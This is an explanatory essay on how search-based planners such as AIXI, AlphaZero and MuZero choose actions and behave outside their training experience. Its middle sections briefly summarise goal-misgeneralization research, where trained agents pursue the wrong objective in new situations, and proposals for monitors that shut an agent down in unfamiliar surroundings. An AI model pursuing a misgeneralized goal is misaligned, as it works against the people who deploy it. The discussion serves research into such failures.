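# How search-based planning agents behave outside their past experience

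## What a search-based planner is and how it chooses an action

A search-based planner is an agent that chooses each action by predicting the consequences of many candidate plans and taking the first step of the plan it rates best. Chess and Go programs work this way, as do many robot controllers. Because such an agent calculates its plan when it needs to act, it can do things it has never done before and that nobody trained it to do. This also makes its past behavior an uncertain guide to what it will do in new situations.

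Every planner of this kind has a model, an evaluation and a search, and any one of them can fail while the other two work properly. The model predicts what follows from an action, such as the position after a chess move or the place where a robot's arm ends up after a motor turns. The evaluation scores the predicted outcome. It may add up the rewards along the way, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. It may also use a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, at the point where the search stops looking ahead. The search determines which plans to run through the model and which of those to select.

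The usual alternative is a learned policy, a trained mapping from situations to actions that involves no comparison of plans when the agent acts. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) make the same distinction in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, where they note that a neural network can store such a policy explicitly, whereas their planning agents have to compute theirs afresh at every time step. For example, when a road is marked closed on its map, a route-finding program plans its next route around the closure without retraining. A learned policy that has always turned left onto that road will probably keep doing so, unless its training included closures.

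### AIXI, the ideal case

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI as a planner with no practical limits at all. Its model covers every computable environment, and its search covers every plan up to the end of its life. The agent and its environment take turns: in cycle *k* the agent sends an action *a*, the environment answers with an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and this goes on until cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

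$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program *q* is one hypothesis about how the environment works, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that output exactly the observations and rewards in question when given the agent's actions. Each program's weight is 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. These starting weights are the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s as a formal version of Occam's razor.

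The choice of *U* is an unresolved issue because the same environment can have a short program on one machine and a longer one on another. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers this dependence slight because changing *U* shifts program lengths only by an additive constant. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats it as more serious, citing later proofs that a badly chosen prior can prevent the agent from ever coming to act optimally.

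The equation needs no extra term for learning. A program's output must include everything the agent has already seen, so a program that would have produced a different past drops out of the sum. When environments are random, Bayes' rule adjusts their weights gradually instead. The agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest observation and reward, then divides by the weighted average of those probabilities across all environments. Suppose two environments each have a weight of 0.5, and the first gave a probability of 0.9 to what just happened and the second 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

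The bracket in the middle is the total reward from now to the end. To its left, the equation alternates between a maximum over the agent's actions and a sum over the environment's possible responses, which becomes an average once the weights are applied. Computer scientists call this pattern expectimax. The order matters because the agent sees the response to its first action before it chooses its second. AIXI therefore compares contingency plans ("if I see this, do that"), of which a fixed list of moves is the simplest kind.

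A made-up case illustrates the equation. An agent faces two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it, and the other permanently ends all reward. The agent considers each button equally likely to be the rewarding one. It can also spend a turn looking behind the panel at the wiring, which gives no reward but shows which button is which. With one turn left, pressing a button has an expected reward of 0.5 and looking has 0, so the agent presses. With three turns left, pressing immediately has an expected total of half of 3, or 1.5. Looking first and then pressing the right button twice gives 2, so the agent looks, even though it gets no reward for curiosity itself.

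The example also shows how much the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the planner considers, can change what an agent does with the same beliefs and the same goal. In the one-line equation, the horizon shrinks as the end of life approaches. Hutter's longer treatment of 2003 also allows the agent to look a fixed number of steps ahead throughout its life, and uses chess to illustrate the danger of a short horizon. A player that maximises only the next reward plays very badly, even if the reward is refined to count the pieces on the board. Other versions discount later rewards instead. Aslanides and colleagues describe the "effective horizon" as the number of steps an agent must plan ahead to take in nearly all of the available reward. If the reward at each step is weighted at 0.99 of the one before, 95 per cent of the total lies within about 300 steps.

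No computer can run AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as its central difficulty. AIXI serves as a standard of ideal behaviour for agents with limited computing power.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) split Hutter's equation into a learning half (the weighted programs) and a planning half (the alternating maxima and sums), and replaced each with an approximation that a computer can run. Even without the difficulty of handling the programs, exact planning would be impractical because it has to follow every action and every possible answer at every step. With four actions, ten possible answers and ten steps, there are about 10^16 branches.

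Monte Carlo tree search avoids most of those branches by sampling. It grows a tree of possible futures from the present situation, adding a little each round.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the present situation at the root, the search walks down the existing tree, choosing an action at each node by a formula that favours actions with good results so far and actions it has seldom tried.
2. *Expansion.* On reaching the edge of the tree, it adds a new node there.
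3. *Evaluation.* It estimates the reward to be had from the new node onwards. In the older programs it does this with a rollout, a quick run through the model with random or rule-of-thumb actions until the game ends or the horizon arrives.
4. *Backup.* It carries the result back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every action along it.

Veness and colleagues use "simulation" only for the third step, while the later DeepMind papers use it for a whole round. A program's search budget is usually a number of simulations in the second sense.

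The classic formula for selection is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. In a state *s* the search takes the action *a* that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *Q* is the average result of the action so far, *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the state, *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and *C* sets the strength of the second term. That term is a bonus for neglect. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and creeps up while the search tries others, so no action stays neglected for ever, and the basic algorithm tries every action at a node once before it applies the formula at all. The tree ends up lopsided, deep along the lines that look good and shallow elsewhere.

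With unlimited simulations, the planner's value estimates converge to the true values under the model. A real agent has limited time, so it chooses an action using the tree it has built when time runs out.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and model predictive control

Trying every move once takes a lot of computation in Go, where a player may have more than 300 legal moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that guides its search with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy prior, and an estimate of the final result, called the value function. The search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to try first, and the estimate replaces the rollout in the evaluation step.

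The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. After each game, training pulls the value estimate towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the distribution of visits from the search, which improves on the network's initial move probabilities. The program does not learn its model of the game, because the programmers supplied the rules. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program of the time, but it lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which concentrates the search on the promising lines.

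The selection formula has to make room for the prior. The variant that does so goes by the name PUCT. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it as

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},\qquad c(s)=1.25+\ln\frac{N(s)+19653}{19652}$$

where *P* is the policy prior and *N*(*s*) is now the total number of visits to all the actions at the node. The factor *c*(*s*) sets the strength of the bonus. It starts at about 1.25 and hardly grows until the visits run into the thousands.

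In a made-up example, a search has visited the moves from one position 100 times in total. Each move has a value between 0 and 1, and an untried move starts at 0.

| Move | Visits | Average value | Policy prior | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.106 | 0.706 |
| B | 30 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.158 | 0.718 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

The search picks B because it has simulated B fewer times, even though A has the higher average. Suppose the new simulation returns a low value of 0.30. Backup lowers B's average to about 0.552 and raises its count to 31. On the next round B scores 0.705 and A scores 0.707, so the search goes back to A.

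UCT would have tried move C at the start. Under PUCT, C's bonus is proportional to its prior of one in a hundred, and if A's estimated value stays about the same, C's score will have reached only about 0.36 after 800 simulations. The program would then choose its move without having tried C once, however good C may be.

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits or draws a move at random in proportion to the visits. Saying that such a program chooses "the plan it rates best" is therefore slightly inaccurate. Visit counts usually agree with the moves' average values, but the two can differ when the search discovers a good move too late to visit it often.

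MuZero, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues, also learns the model. One network turns recent observations into a string of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a proposed action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the policy prior and the value from any hidden state. The networks are trained only to get the rewards, values and action probabilities right, so the hidden state need not resemble the real board or screen. The designers trained the chain of predictions over five imagined steps at a time. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules.

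The program consults the list of legal moves only for the real position at the root. Further down the tree, the search can consider illegal moves and continue past the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this workable because the network quickly learns to give hardly any probability to actions that never occur in its training games.

MuZero also played Atari video games well with a budget of one simulation per decision, which amounts to acting on the policy prior alone. So a system of this kind contains a learned policy, and the budget determines how far the search can depart from it.

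Model predictive control, common in robotics and industrial process control, usually plans without a search tree. At each step, the controller runs many action sequences of a fixed length through its model and picks the one with the best predicted total. It carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

### Two senses of "out of distribution"

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the data a system learned from. A learned policy takes a situation as input and returns an action, so only the situation can be out of distribution for it.

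A planner can also do poorly outside its past experience. AlphaZero's value function and policy prior may both be poor in a chess position unlike any from its self-play games, but its model will still be exact, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. MuZero learns its model, so its model may be wrong there too.

But a planner can also go beyond its data in a familiar situation, by considering a plan it has never tried. For example, a warehouse robot may have driven round the same stack of pallets every day for a year when its search considers pushing the stack aside. The robot's model has no data on what happens when pallets are pushed, but it still returns a prediction, and if the prediction is favourable the robot acts on it. A learned policy in the same aisle would not predict the result of pushing, so a wrong prediction could not affect its choice.

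This second sense matters because searching means evaluating actions the agent may never take. Most of the positions AlphaZero evaluates when choosing an ordinary move will never appear on the board, and many follow from moves that neither player would seriously consider. How far a planner strays from familiar actions depends on its design. A policy prior keeps the search close to the kinds of action that did well in training, as in MuZero's neglect of illegal moves, but sometimes makes it ignore a good action, like C in the table. A controller that draws its action sequences at random has no such restraint. A larger search budget lets either kind of planner stray further.

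AIXI uses its history in place of a training set. Past observations eliminate programs that predict the wrong results for actions the agent took. Programs that fit this history but differ about actions the agent has never taken all remain, with the weights the prior gave them.

This suggests an order of steps for predicting what a planner will do, such as when the warehouse robot starts work in a new building. The first step is to work out the best plan for the robot's goal in that building, rather than extrapolate from its habits, because a planner with a sound model and enough search will find that plan or one about as good. The second is to check whether the robot's search can reach the plan, which may take forty steps when the robot looks ahead ten, or may begin with an action to which the policy prior gives almost no weight. If the search can reach it, the third step is to check what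 the robot believes about actions it has never tried. A wrong belief that pushing pallets is dangerous will keep it away from a good plan, and it will choose a bad plan if it wrongly believes that pushing is harmless. The last step is to look for places where the model or the value function overestimates how good a plan is. A search that takes the highest-rated of thousands of plans tends to pick one whose rating is too high, so the most likely surprise is a plan that only the robot rates as excellent.

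## Working out the plan when the model and the goal still hold

A good way to predict a planner's action is to work out the best plan for its goal, because the planner does the same calculation when it acts. A new goal can therefore change its action as quickly as a road closure can.

In a made-up example, a delivery van drives from its depot to the same customer every morning. The bridge takes 12 minutes, a tunnel takes 17 minutes and costs a £4 toll, and a ring road takes 22 minutes. The van has always used the bridge. One morning the city closes it for the first time, with a barrier six minutes from the depot, so a van that tries the bridge loses 12 minutes driving to the barrier and back before it can start on another route. The table gives the value of each choice as minus the minutes it takes. In the last column, the company has also set the planner to count each pound of toll as two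 minutes.

| First choice | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Bridge closed, tolls count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −12 | −29 | −34 |
| Tunnel | −17 | −17 | −25 |
| Ring road | −22 | −22 | −22 |

A planner whose map shows that the bridge is closed takes the tunnel, even though it has never driven through it. If the company tells it to count tolls, it takes the ring road that same morning. A learned policy that always turns towards the bridge at the depot will do so in both cases.

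Q-learning, a common way of training agents by reward, falls between the two. The agent stores a learned value for each action and takes the action with the highest value, without predicting what will follow. Suppose a Q-learning van starts with the correct values for an open bridge, and each trip moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the actual result. The first wasted trip lowers the bridge's value from −12 to −13.7. The van keeps choosing the bridge until the fourth wasted trip lowers its value to about −17.8, below the tunnel's value. A planner whose map lacked the closure would also drive to the barrier on the first morning, but it would correct its model on seeing the barrier and go straight to the tunnel the next day.

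The planner needs the map to estimate how long the tunnel would take because it has no experience of the tunnel, just as the warehouse robot has no experience of pushing pallets.

Somebody must also be able to change the goal without retraining the planner. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes a common picture of agents like AIXI, in which the planner and the utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) are separate modules and a designer can combine any planner with any goal. The van fits this picture, but MuZero fits it only partly, because it learns both its value function and its policy prior by training on one reward. If a programmer replaced only the part that predicts rewards, MuZero would still search first through actions that served the old goal and use that goal to score the point where the search stops.

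### What the goal lets an observer predict

Anyone with the map and the company's instructions can predict the van's exact route, because there are only three routes to compare. In chess, an observer usually cannot predict a strong player's moves but can often predict who will win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this point in his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence". He calls the observer's position Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers therefore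 had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that played better than they did. They could still predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this limit applies to people working without a machine's help; a second copy of the program could reproduce the moves.

A thought experiment in the first entry shows that confidence about a game's result can rest on more than predictions of the moves. Suppose that at every turn, Deep Blue's opponent assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue could legally make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the opponent should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something better than the moves that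 looked best, so the opponent should expect to do worse, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a bad move.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that about half of many coin tosses will predictably be heads, although nobody can predict a single toss and a coin is not intelligent. But the probability of heads on each toss already implies that total. The opponent's probabilities for Deep Blue's moves do not imply that Deep Blue will win, since they are the same for RandomBlue. To predict the win, the opponent also has to know that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the result. Choosing actions for their effect does not require much intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on and off at times that depend on the weather and the number of people in the room, but anyone can predict that the room will stay near that temperature.

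When a warehouse robot with a good record works in a new building, an observer can be more confident that it will get the goods to the loading bay than about which route it will take. If the robot makes an odd turn, it may have found a short cut.

Arbital notes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where the observer may already know the best play and so can predict the actions as well as the result. Noughts and crosses is one example, and the van's three routes are another.

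An observer can mispredict the result by having the wrong goal in mind. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from what its past actions had in common, but several goals may fit the same record, and such inference has formal limits. Suppose the van's customer is next door to the town's only charging station. A year of trips fits the goal of delivering parcels and the goal of reaching the charger equally well. The observer can distinguish these goals only when the customer and the charger are in different places.

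Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that trained agents can keep their abilities outside the training distribution but use them for the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing useful in a new situation. An observer can read a planner's goal in its code if programmers wrote it there, but if the planner learns its reward or value function from examples, it can again be unclear which goal it is pursuing.

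The prediction can also fail because the planner is weak in the new situation. Deep Blue's record is evidence that it would win an ordinary game of chess, but much weaker evidence that it would win from an unusual position that its search or evaluation handles badly. It also couldn't force a win from a lost position, since no player can.

### Whether intelligent behaviour needs familiar machinery

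In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that any part of a model that behaves intelligently must have been active in training, because only training made it intelligent. He was discussing models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. On his argument, such a model can still act competently far from its training data, but only by using machinery that also ran in training, under different conditions. The same holds when the competent behaviour is harmful. Christiano found this encouraging, because it means that researchers could look for dangerous machinery by studying the model on its training data.

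*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online discussion of the claim, starts from a stronger version in which an agent too far from its training data to pursue the intended goal will not act intelligently either. One commenter rejected this, while agreeing that any machinery that works in the new situation must have worked in training too. The commenter argued that the machinery does the same thing in the new situation but need not be directed at the same goal. Another pointed out that a model's good behaviour and its abilities both depend on abstractions that held in training, and that the ones behind its good behaviour may fail sooner than the ones behind its abilities. The person who started the discussion also suggested that a network may have components whose inputs stay familiar when the overall situation is new.

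Tree search is a clear example of such machinery. AlphaZero runs the same search procedure in every position, as it did throughout training, but in an unfamiliar position the search may produce a plan that never came up in a training game. So even if Christiano is right about the machinery, an observer has no reason to expect only familiar plans. His argument does help locate AlphaZero's weak points, which are the value function and the policy prior, the only parts whose competence comes from training.

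One participant in the discussion proposed shutting an agent down whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar. A separate network would try to compress the agent's sensor data using patterns from training, and would shut the agent down if too much of the data didn't fit those patterns. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw daylight would stop. Another participant replied that a new machine on the factory floor might compress well and still require behaviour the robot had never learned. Planning adds another difficulty because an agent can choose a new action in familiar surroundings. A robot about to push a stack of pallets for the first time sees the same aisle it sees every day. The first participant also suggested comparing the robot's predictions with what actually happens and stopping it when the errors build up. This could catch a bad plan to push the pallets, but only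 after the robot had started pushing.

### Search on problems outside the training set

*Guiding Search with Generalized Policies for Probabilistic Planning* (Shen, Trevizan and colleagues, 2019) tested a learned policy and a search planner on the same problems, separately and together. The policy was an action schema network, a neural network whose connections link each action to the facts it needs or changes, so one network can handle problems of any size from the same family. The search planner was a variant of UCT that had the exact rules and the goal, and used a general-purpose formula to estimate the remaining cost of reaching the goal.

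In the first experiment, the network trained only on taking apart towers of 2 to 10 blocks and putting the blocks on a table. It was then tested on building a single tower out of 5 to 20 blocks. The network never succeeded, but search alone succeeded almost every time at every size. The network failed because it had learned the opposite task, whereas the search worked from the new goal.

Shen and colleagues also combined the two by giving the search a bonus for trying the network's preferred actions. An action's bonus shrank each time the search tried it, so evidence from the search could eventually outweigh the network's bad preferences. With the weakest bonus, the combination succeeded nearly every time with up to 17 blocks. A bonus five times as strong reduced this to 15 blocks, and one ten times as strong reduced it to 11. A planner with a misleading policy prior can therefore recover,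 but it needs more search.

A poor policy can also help search. In another set of problems, putting a block down could destroy it or the table. On one such problem, the network alone failed in all 30 attempts and search alone succeeded in 5, but the two together succeeded in 10 at the middle bonus setting. At the weaker and stronger settings, they succeeded in only 4. Shen and colleagues warn that, with 30 attempts per problem, chance could affect the results.

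In the third experiment, by contrast, the network outperformed search. A driver has to deliver a pizza along a road with toll booths and then return. Driving through a booth without paying saves time, but it angers the operator, who then has a 50 per cent chance of crushing the car the next time it passes. The best plan is to pay only on the way out. The network learned this from problems with one to five booths and solved every problem with up to 15. Search alone was fully reliable only with two or three. With four booths, its successful runs took about 65 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 seconds for the network.

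The search failed even though its rules and goal were correct. The benefit of paying a toll appears only on the return journey, many steps later, and the formula for estimating the remaining cost in effect counted only one pass through each booth. An observer who knew the goal and trusted the planner's competence would have predicted a safe delivery and often been wrong. When Shen and colleagues used the network's top choices for the rollouts, the search solved all the problems, because each rollout now included a complete successful trip.

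### What planning adds in MuZero

MuZero is a less clean test than the block problems because it learns its model, value function and policy prior together. The main experiments on how planning helps it generalise date from 2020 and 2021. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later methods influenced by MuZero, including ones that learn from less data and ones for environments that involve chance. The scores from the earlier experiments are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can achieve, but the experiments do separate the effects of the agent's different parts.

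Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched off search in different parts of MuZero's training and use (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020). They tested the agents on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robot control. They scored the agents on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero program gets 100.

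| Where the agent uses full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

MuZero got most of the benefit of search during training, when its network learned from what the search had found. In the final test, search added only about ten points, although it was crucial in Go and in one of the control tasks. An observer could therefore often predict MuZero's behavior on familiar tasks fairly well from its policy prior alone.

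Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search would help more in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then put them in new ones. More search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which scores dropped sharply. They then gave the search the game's own simulator, so its predictions were exact. This helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes, and started to fall at 3,125 simulations.

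Because the simulator was exact, model errors could not explain the fall, and Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to the value function and the policy prior. A further test on the original tasks supports this. When they replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, performance collapsed even with the simulator. They attribute the collapse to the value function's larger errors on actions that the policy rarely takes, all of which breadth-first search evaluates.

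This may explain why search worked so well for Shen and colleagues' block towers and so poorly in the mazes. The towers' cost estimates came from a formula that needed no training, so they were no worse on a task the network had never seen. MuZero, by contrast, scored its unfinished plans with a network trained on other mazes.

The following year, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent they built to be as similar to it as possible. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels it had never seen. On a scale where the maximum score is 1, MuZero averaged 0.50 and the Q-learning agent 0.36.

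Searching during play accounts for only part of this difference. Anand and colleagues also trained a version of the Q-learning agent that learned a model but did not plan with it, and it scored 0.45. Learning to predict had apparently given the network a better representation of the game, which helped it choose actions without search. Planning with the model accounted for the remaining 0.05, which includes the effect of MuZero's planning during training as well as play.

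Improving the model had a larger effect. When Anand and colleagues also trained MuZero's network to predict its own future internal states, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.64. In a chase game, the standard MuZero model held precise information about the player's position only for the present moment, while a version trained to reconstruct the screen could predict the position several steps ahead. Without that information, a planner in the game with new levels can't reliably predict where its own character will be.

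The rules and the goal of each game stayed largely the same on the new Procgen levels. To test new goals, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6 per cent of attempts on those tasks. On new tasks, it succeeded in 26.5 per cent of attempts and the Q-learning agent in 6.8 per cent. After training on 45 tasks, the success rates on new tasks were 17.7 per cent for MuZero and 10.8 per cent for Q-learning.

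These scores are low for a planner that should be able to respond to a new goal immediately. MuZero had learned to predict reward from its training tasks, and the experimenters did not give it the new reward function. Anand and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be finding out what the new task rewards, along with a model that had learned mostly about the old tasks. After further practice on the new tasks, MuZero's success rate rose to 94.1 per cent in the 10-task version and 76.7 per cent in the 45-task one. The delivery van needed no practice because the company could tell it that tolls now counted.

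## Estimating what the search budget can find

A planner that knows its goal and has an accurate model can still miss the best plan, because it has to stop searching before it has considered every possibility. An observer who has worked out the best plan therefore also needs to estimate whether the planner can find it in the time it has. A plan is harder to find if it is long, contains many unlikely choices, or has early steps that score poorly in the search.

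### From AIXI to programs that run

AIXI does not have this problem because its search is unlimited, but no computer can run it, even slowly. Its calculation needs the weight of every program that reproduces the agent's history, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right output. A computer could run all the programs for longer and longer and get closer to AIXI's choice, but there would be no way to tell how close it was. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as "only asymptotically computable".

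Hutter's 2003 treatment includes a version of AIXI with limited computation, called AIXItl. It considers only decision-making programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for up to *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because a program could be chosen for an inflated estimate, AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate their reward. Hutter showed that AIXItl does at least as well as any other program that has such a proof and keeps to the same limits.

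There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, and each program runs for a microsecond. One decision would then take about three million times the age of the universe.

Veness and colleagues cut the computing time to seconds by giving up AIXI's generality. Their program, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only environments in which the next observation depends on a limited stretch of recent history. A technique called context tree weighting efficiently averages the predictions of all these models, and tree search replaces the full comparison of plans. The test problems were small, and included mazes, noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. The agent learned to play at or near the best possible level in most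 of them, but not in Pac-Man, by far the largest problem. An observer who assumed that the trained agent would follow the best strategy could therefore predict its play in noughts and crosses, but would overestimate how well it plays Pac-Man.

An agent can also search less by learning to predict its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a weighted set of environments, but it also has a weighted set of policies, which are hypotheses about its own behaviour. It uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the policies that predicted its past actions. Self-AIXI rates an action by calculating the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It therefore searches for the best action only at the current step, whereas AIXI does so at every step to the end of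 its life.

The earlier two-button example shows the difference. With three turns left, AIXI looks behind the panel, because looking is worth 2 and pressing a button is worth 1.5. Suppose Self-AIXI has no useful record of its own behaviour and expects to press a button at random on every later turn. Looking is then worth only 0.75, because the agent does not expect to use what it sees, so it presses a button immediately, which is worth 0.875. If its record later leads it to expect that it will press whichever button it knows to be right, looking is worth 2 again and it looks.

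Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time, under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's shortfall from the best possible result is not much larger after actions it rarely takes than after its usual ones. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this holds outside some exotic cases. In their experiments with practical approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI version performed better in three environments and equally well in two.

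Two AIXI agents with the same beliefs about the world and the same time left will rate every action identically, but two Self-AIXI agents may not if their habits differ. An observer can therefore learn something about how a Self-AIXI agent rates actions from its habits, which would be irrelevant for AIXI, at least until the behaviour of Self-AIXI and AIXI converges.

### How quickly random search fails

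Many practical planners draw a set of plans at random and keep the best. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of states to show how badly this can work even when the model and the value function are both perfect. In each state, one action moves the agent along the chain, and every other action sends it to a dead end it can't leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

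With *A* actions to choose from, a random plan of *n* steps has a chance of 1/*A*^*n* of staying on the chain. If the planner draws *m* plans, the chance that at least one of them stays on it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^{n}}\right)^{m}$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 randomly sampled plans, the chance of finding the only plan that works is about 0.63 for a horizon of 3 steps and about one in ten million for a horizon of 10. When every sampled plan leads to the dead end, they all score zero and the planner can't rank them. If it picks one at random, its first action will be wrong about nine times in ten.

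The planner would do better by planning fewer steps ahead. With a horizon of one step, 1,000 random draws will almost certainly include the right action, and the perfect value function will assign the correct value to the state it leads to. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why planners of this kind often look only three steps ahead. A learned model's errors also build up less over a short horizon.

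A planner that draws its actions from a policy prior can do much better or much worse than one that picks them uniformly at random. The table shows its chances, again for 1,000 plans, when the prior's probability for the right action replaces 1/*A* in the formula.

| Horizon | Right action drawn 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
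| 3 | 0.63 | over 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.01 | over 0.999 | 10^−7 |
| 10 | 10^−7 | 0.62 | 10^−17 |

If the prior gives the right action a probability of one half at each step, search finds a ten-step plan about as easily as random search finds a three-step plan. But search will almost never find even a three-step plan when the prior gives the right actions very low probability. This is a problem in unfamiliar situations, where the best plan may consist of actions that were rarely useful in training.

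The chain is an extreme case because only one sequence works. A warehouse robot that takes a wrong turn can usually turn back, and several routes may be nearly as good as the best. An observer can estimate whether such a robot will find a plan by counting the steps at which only one or two choices can still lead to the goal. Forty steps down an open aisle may include no such steps, whereas squeezing past a badly parked forklift may require five in a row.

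### When tree search looks in the wrong place

Tree search uses its early results to decide where to look next, so it does not have to find a whole plan by chance. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proved that UCT's estimates converge to the true values and derived bounds on its error after a finite number of simulations. But when early results are misleading, convergence may take far longer than any real program can run.

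Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed an example in which every early result is misleading. At each step, the agent can stop and take a reward or continue. In a ten-step version, stopping immediately gives 0.9, stopping after one step gives 0.8, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. The search first finds the 0.9. When it tries continuing, it finds 0.8, then 0.7. Continuing looks worse the further it explores, so it spends nearly all its simulations on stopping early.

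UCT's bonus for neglected actions is meant to prevent this, but it is too small. Coquelin and Munos explain that the bonus would be large enough if the results below a node always came from the same distribution. The distribution changes because the search takes different paths below that node as it learns.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an error in the original proofs and extended the result to the selection formula in AlphaZero. A chain of 20 steps with two actions at each step has only about a million possible plans, so a computer could try them all. But with a policy prior that gives both actions equal probability and an exploration constant of 4, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77. (The paper prints an even larger number for this case, which does not follow from the formula.)

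Few real problems are this misleading. Orseau and Munos note that the bound would not apply to a search that never repeats a finished line of play. A good policy prior or value function could also lead the search past the false clues. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a practical number of simulations. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) tests another search method on the same chain and warns that the example does not show that method to be better in general.

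Still, based on the chain, an observer should expect tree search to miss plans that look worse for several steps before they lead to a better result. Paying at the toll booths in the experiments by Shen and colleagues was a mild case of this.

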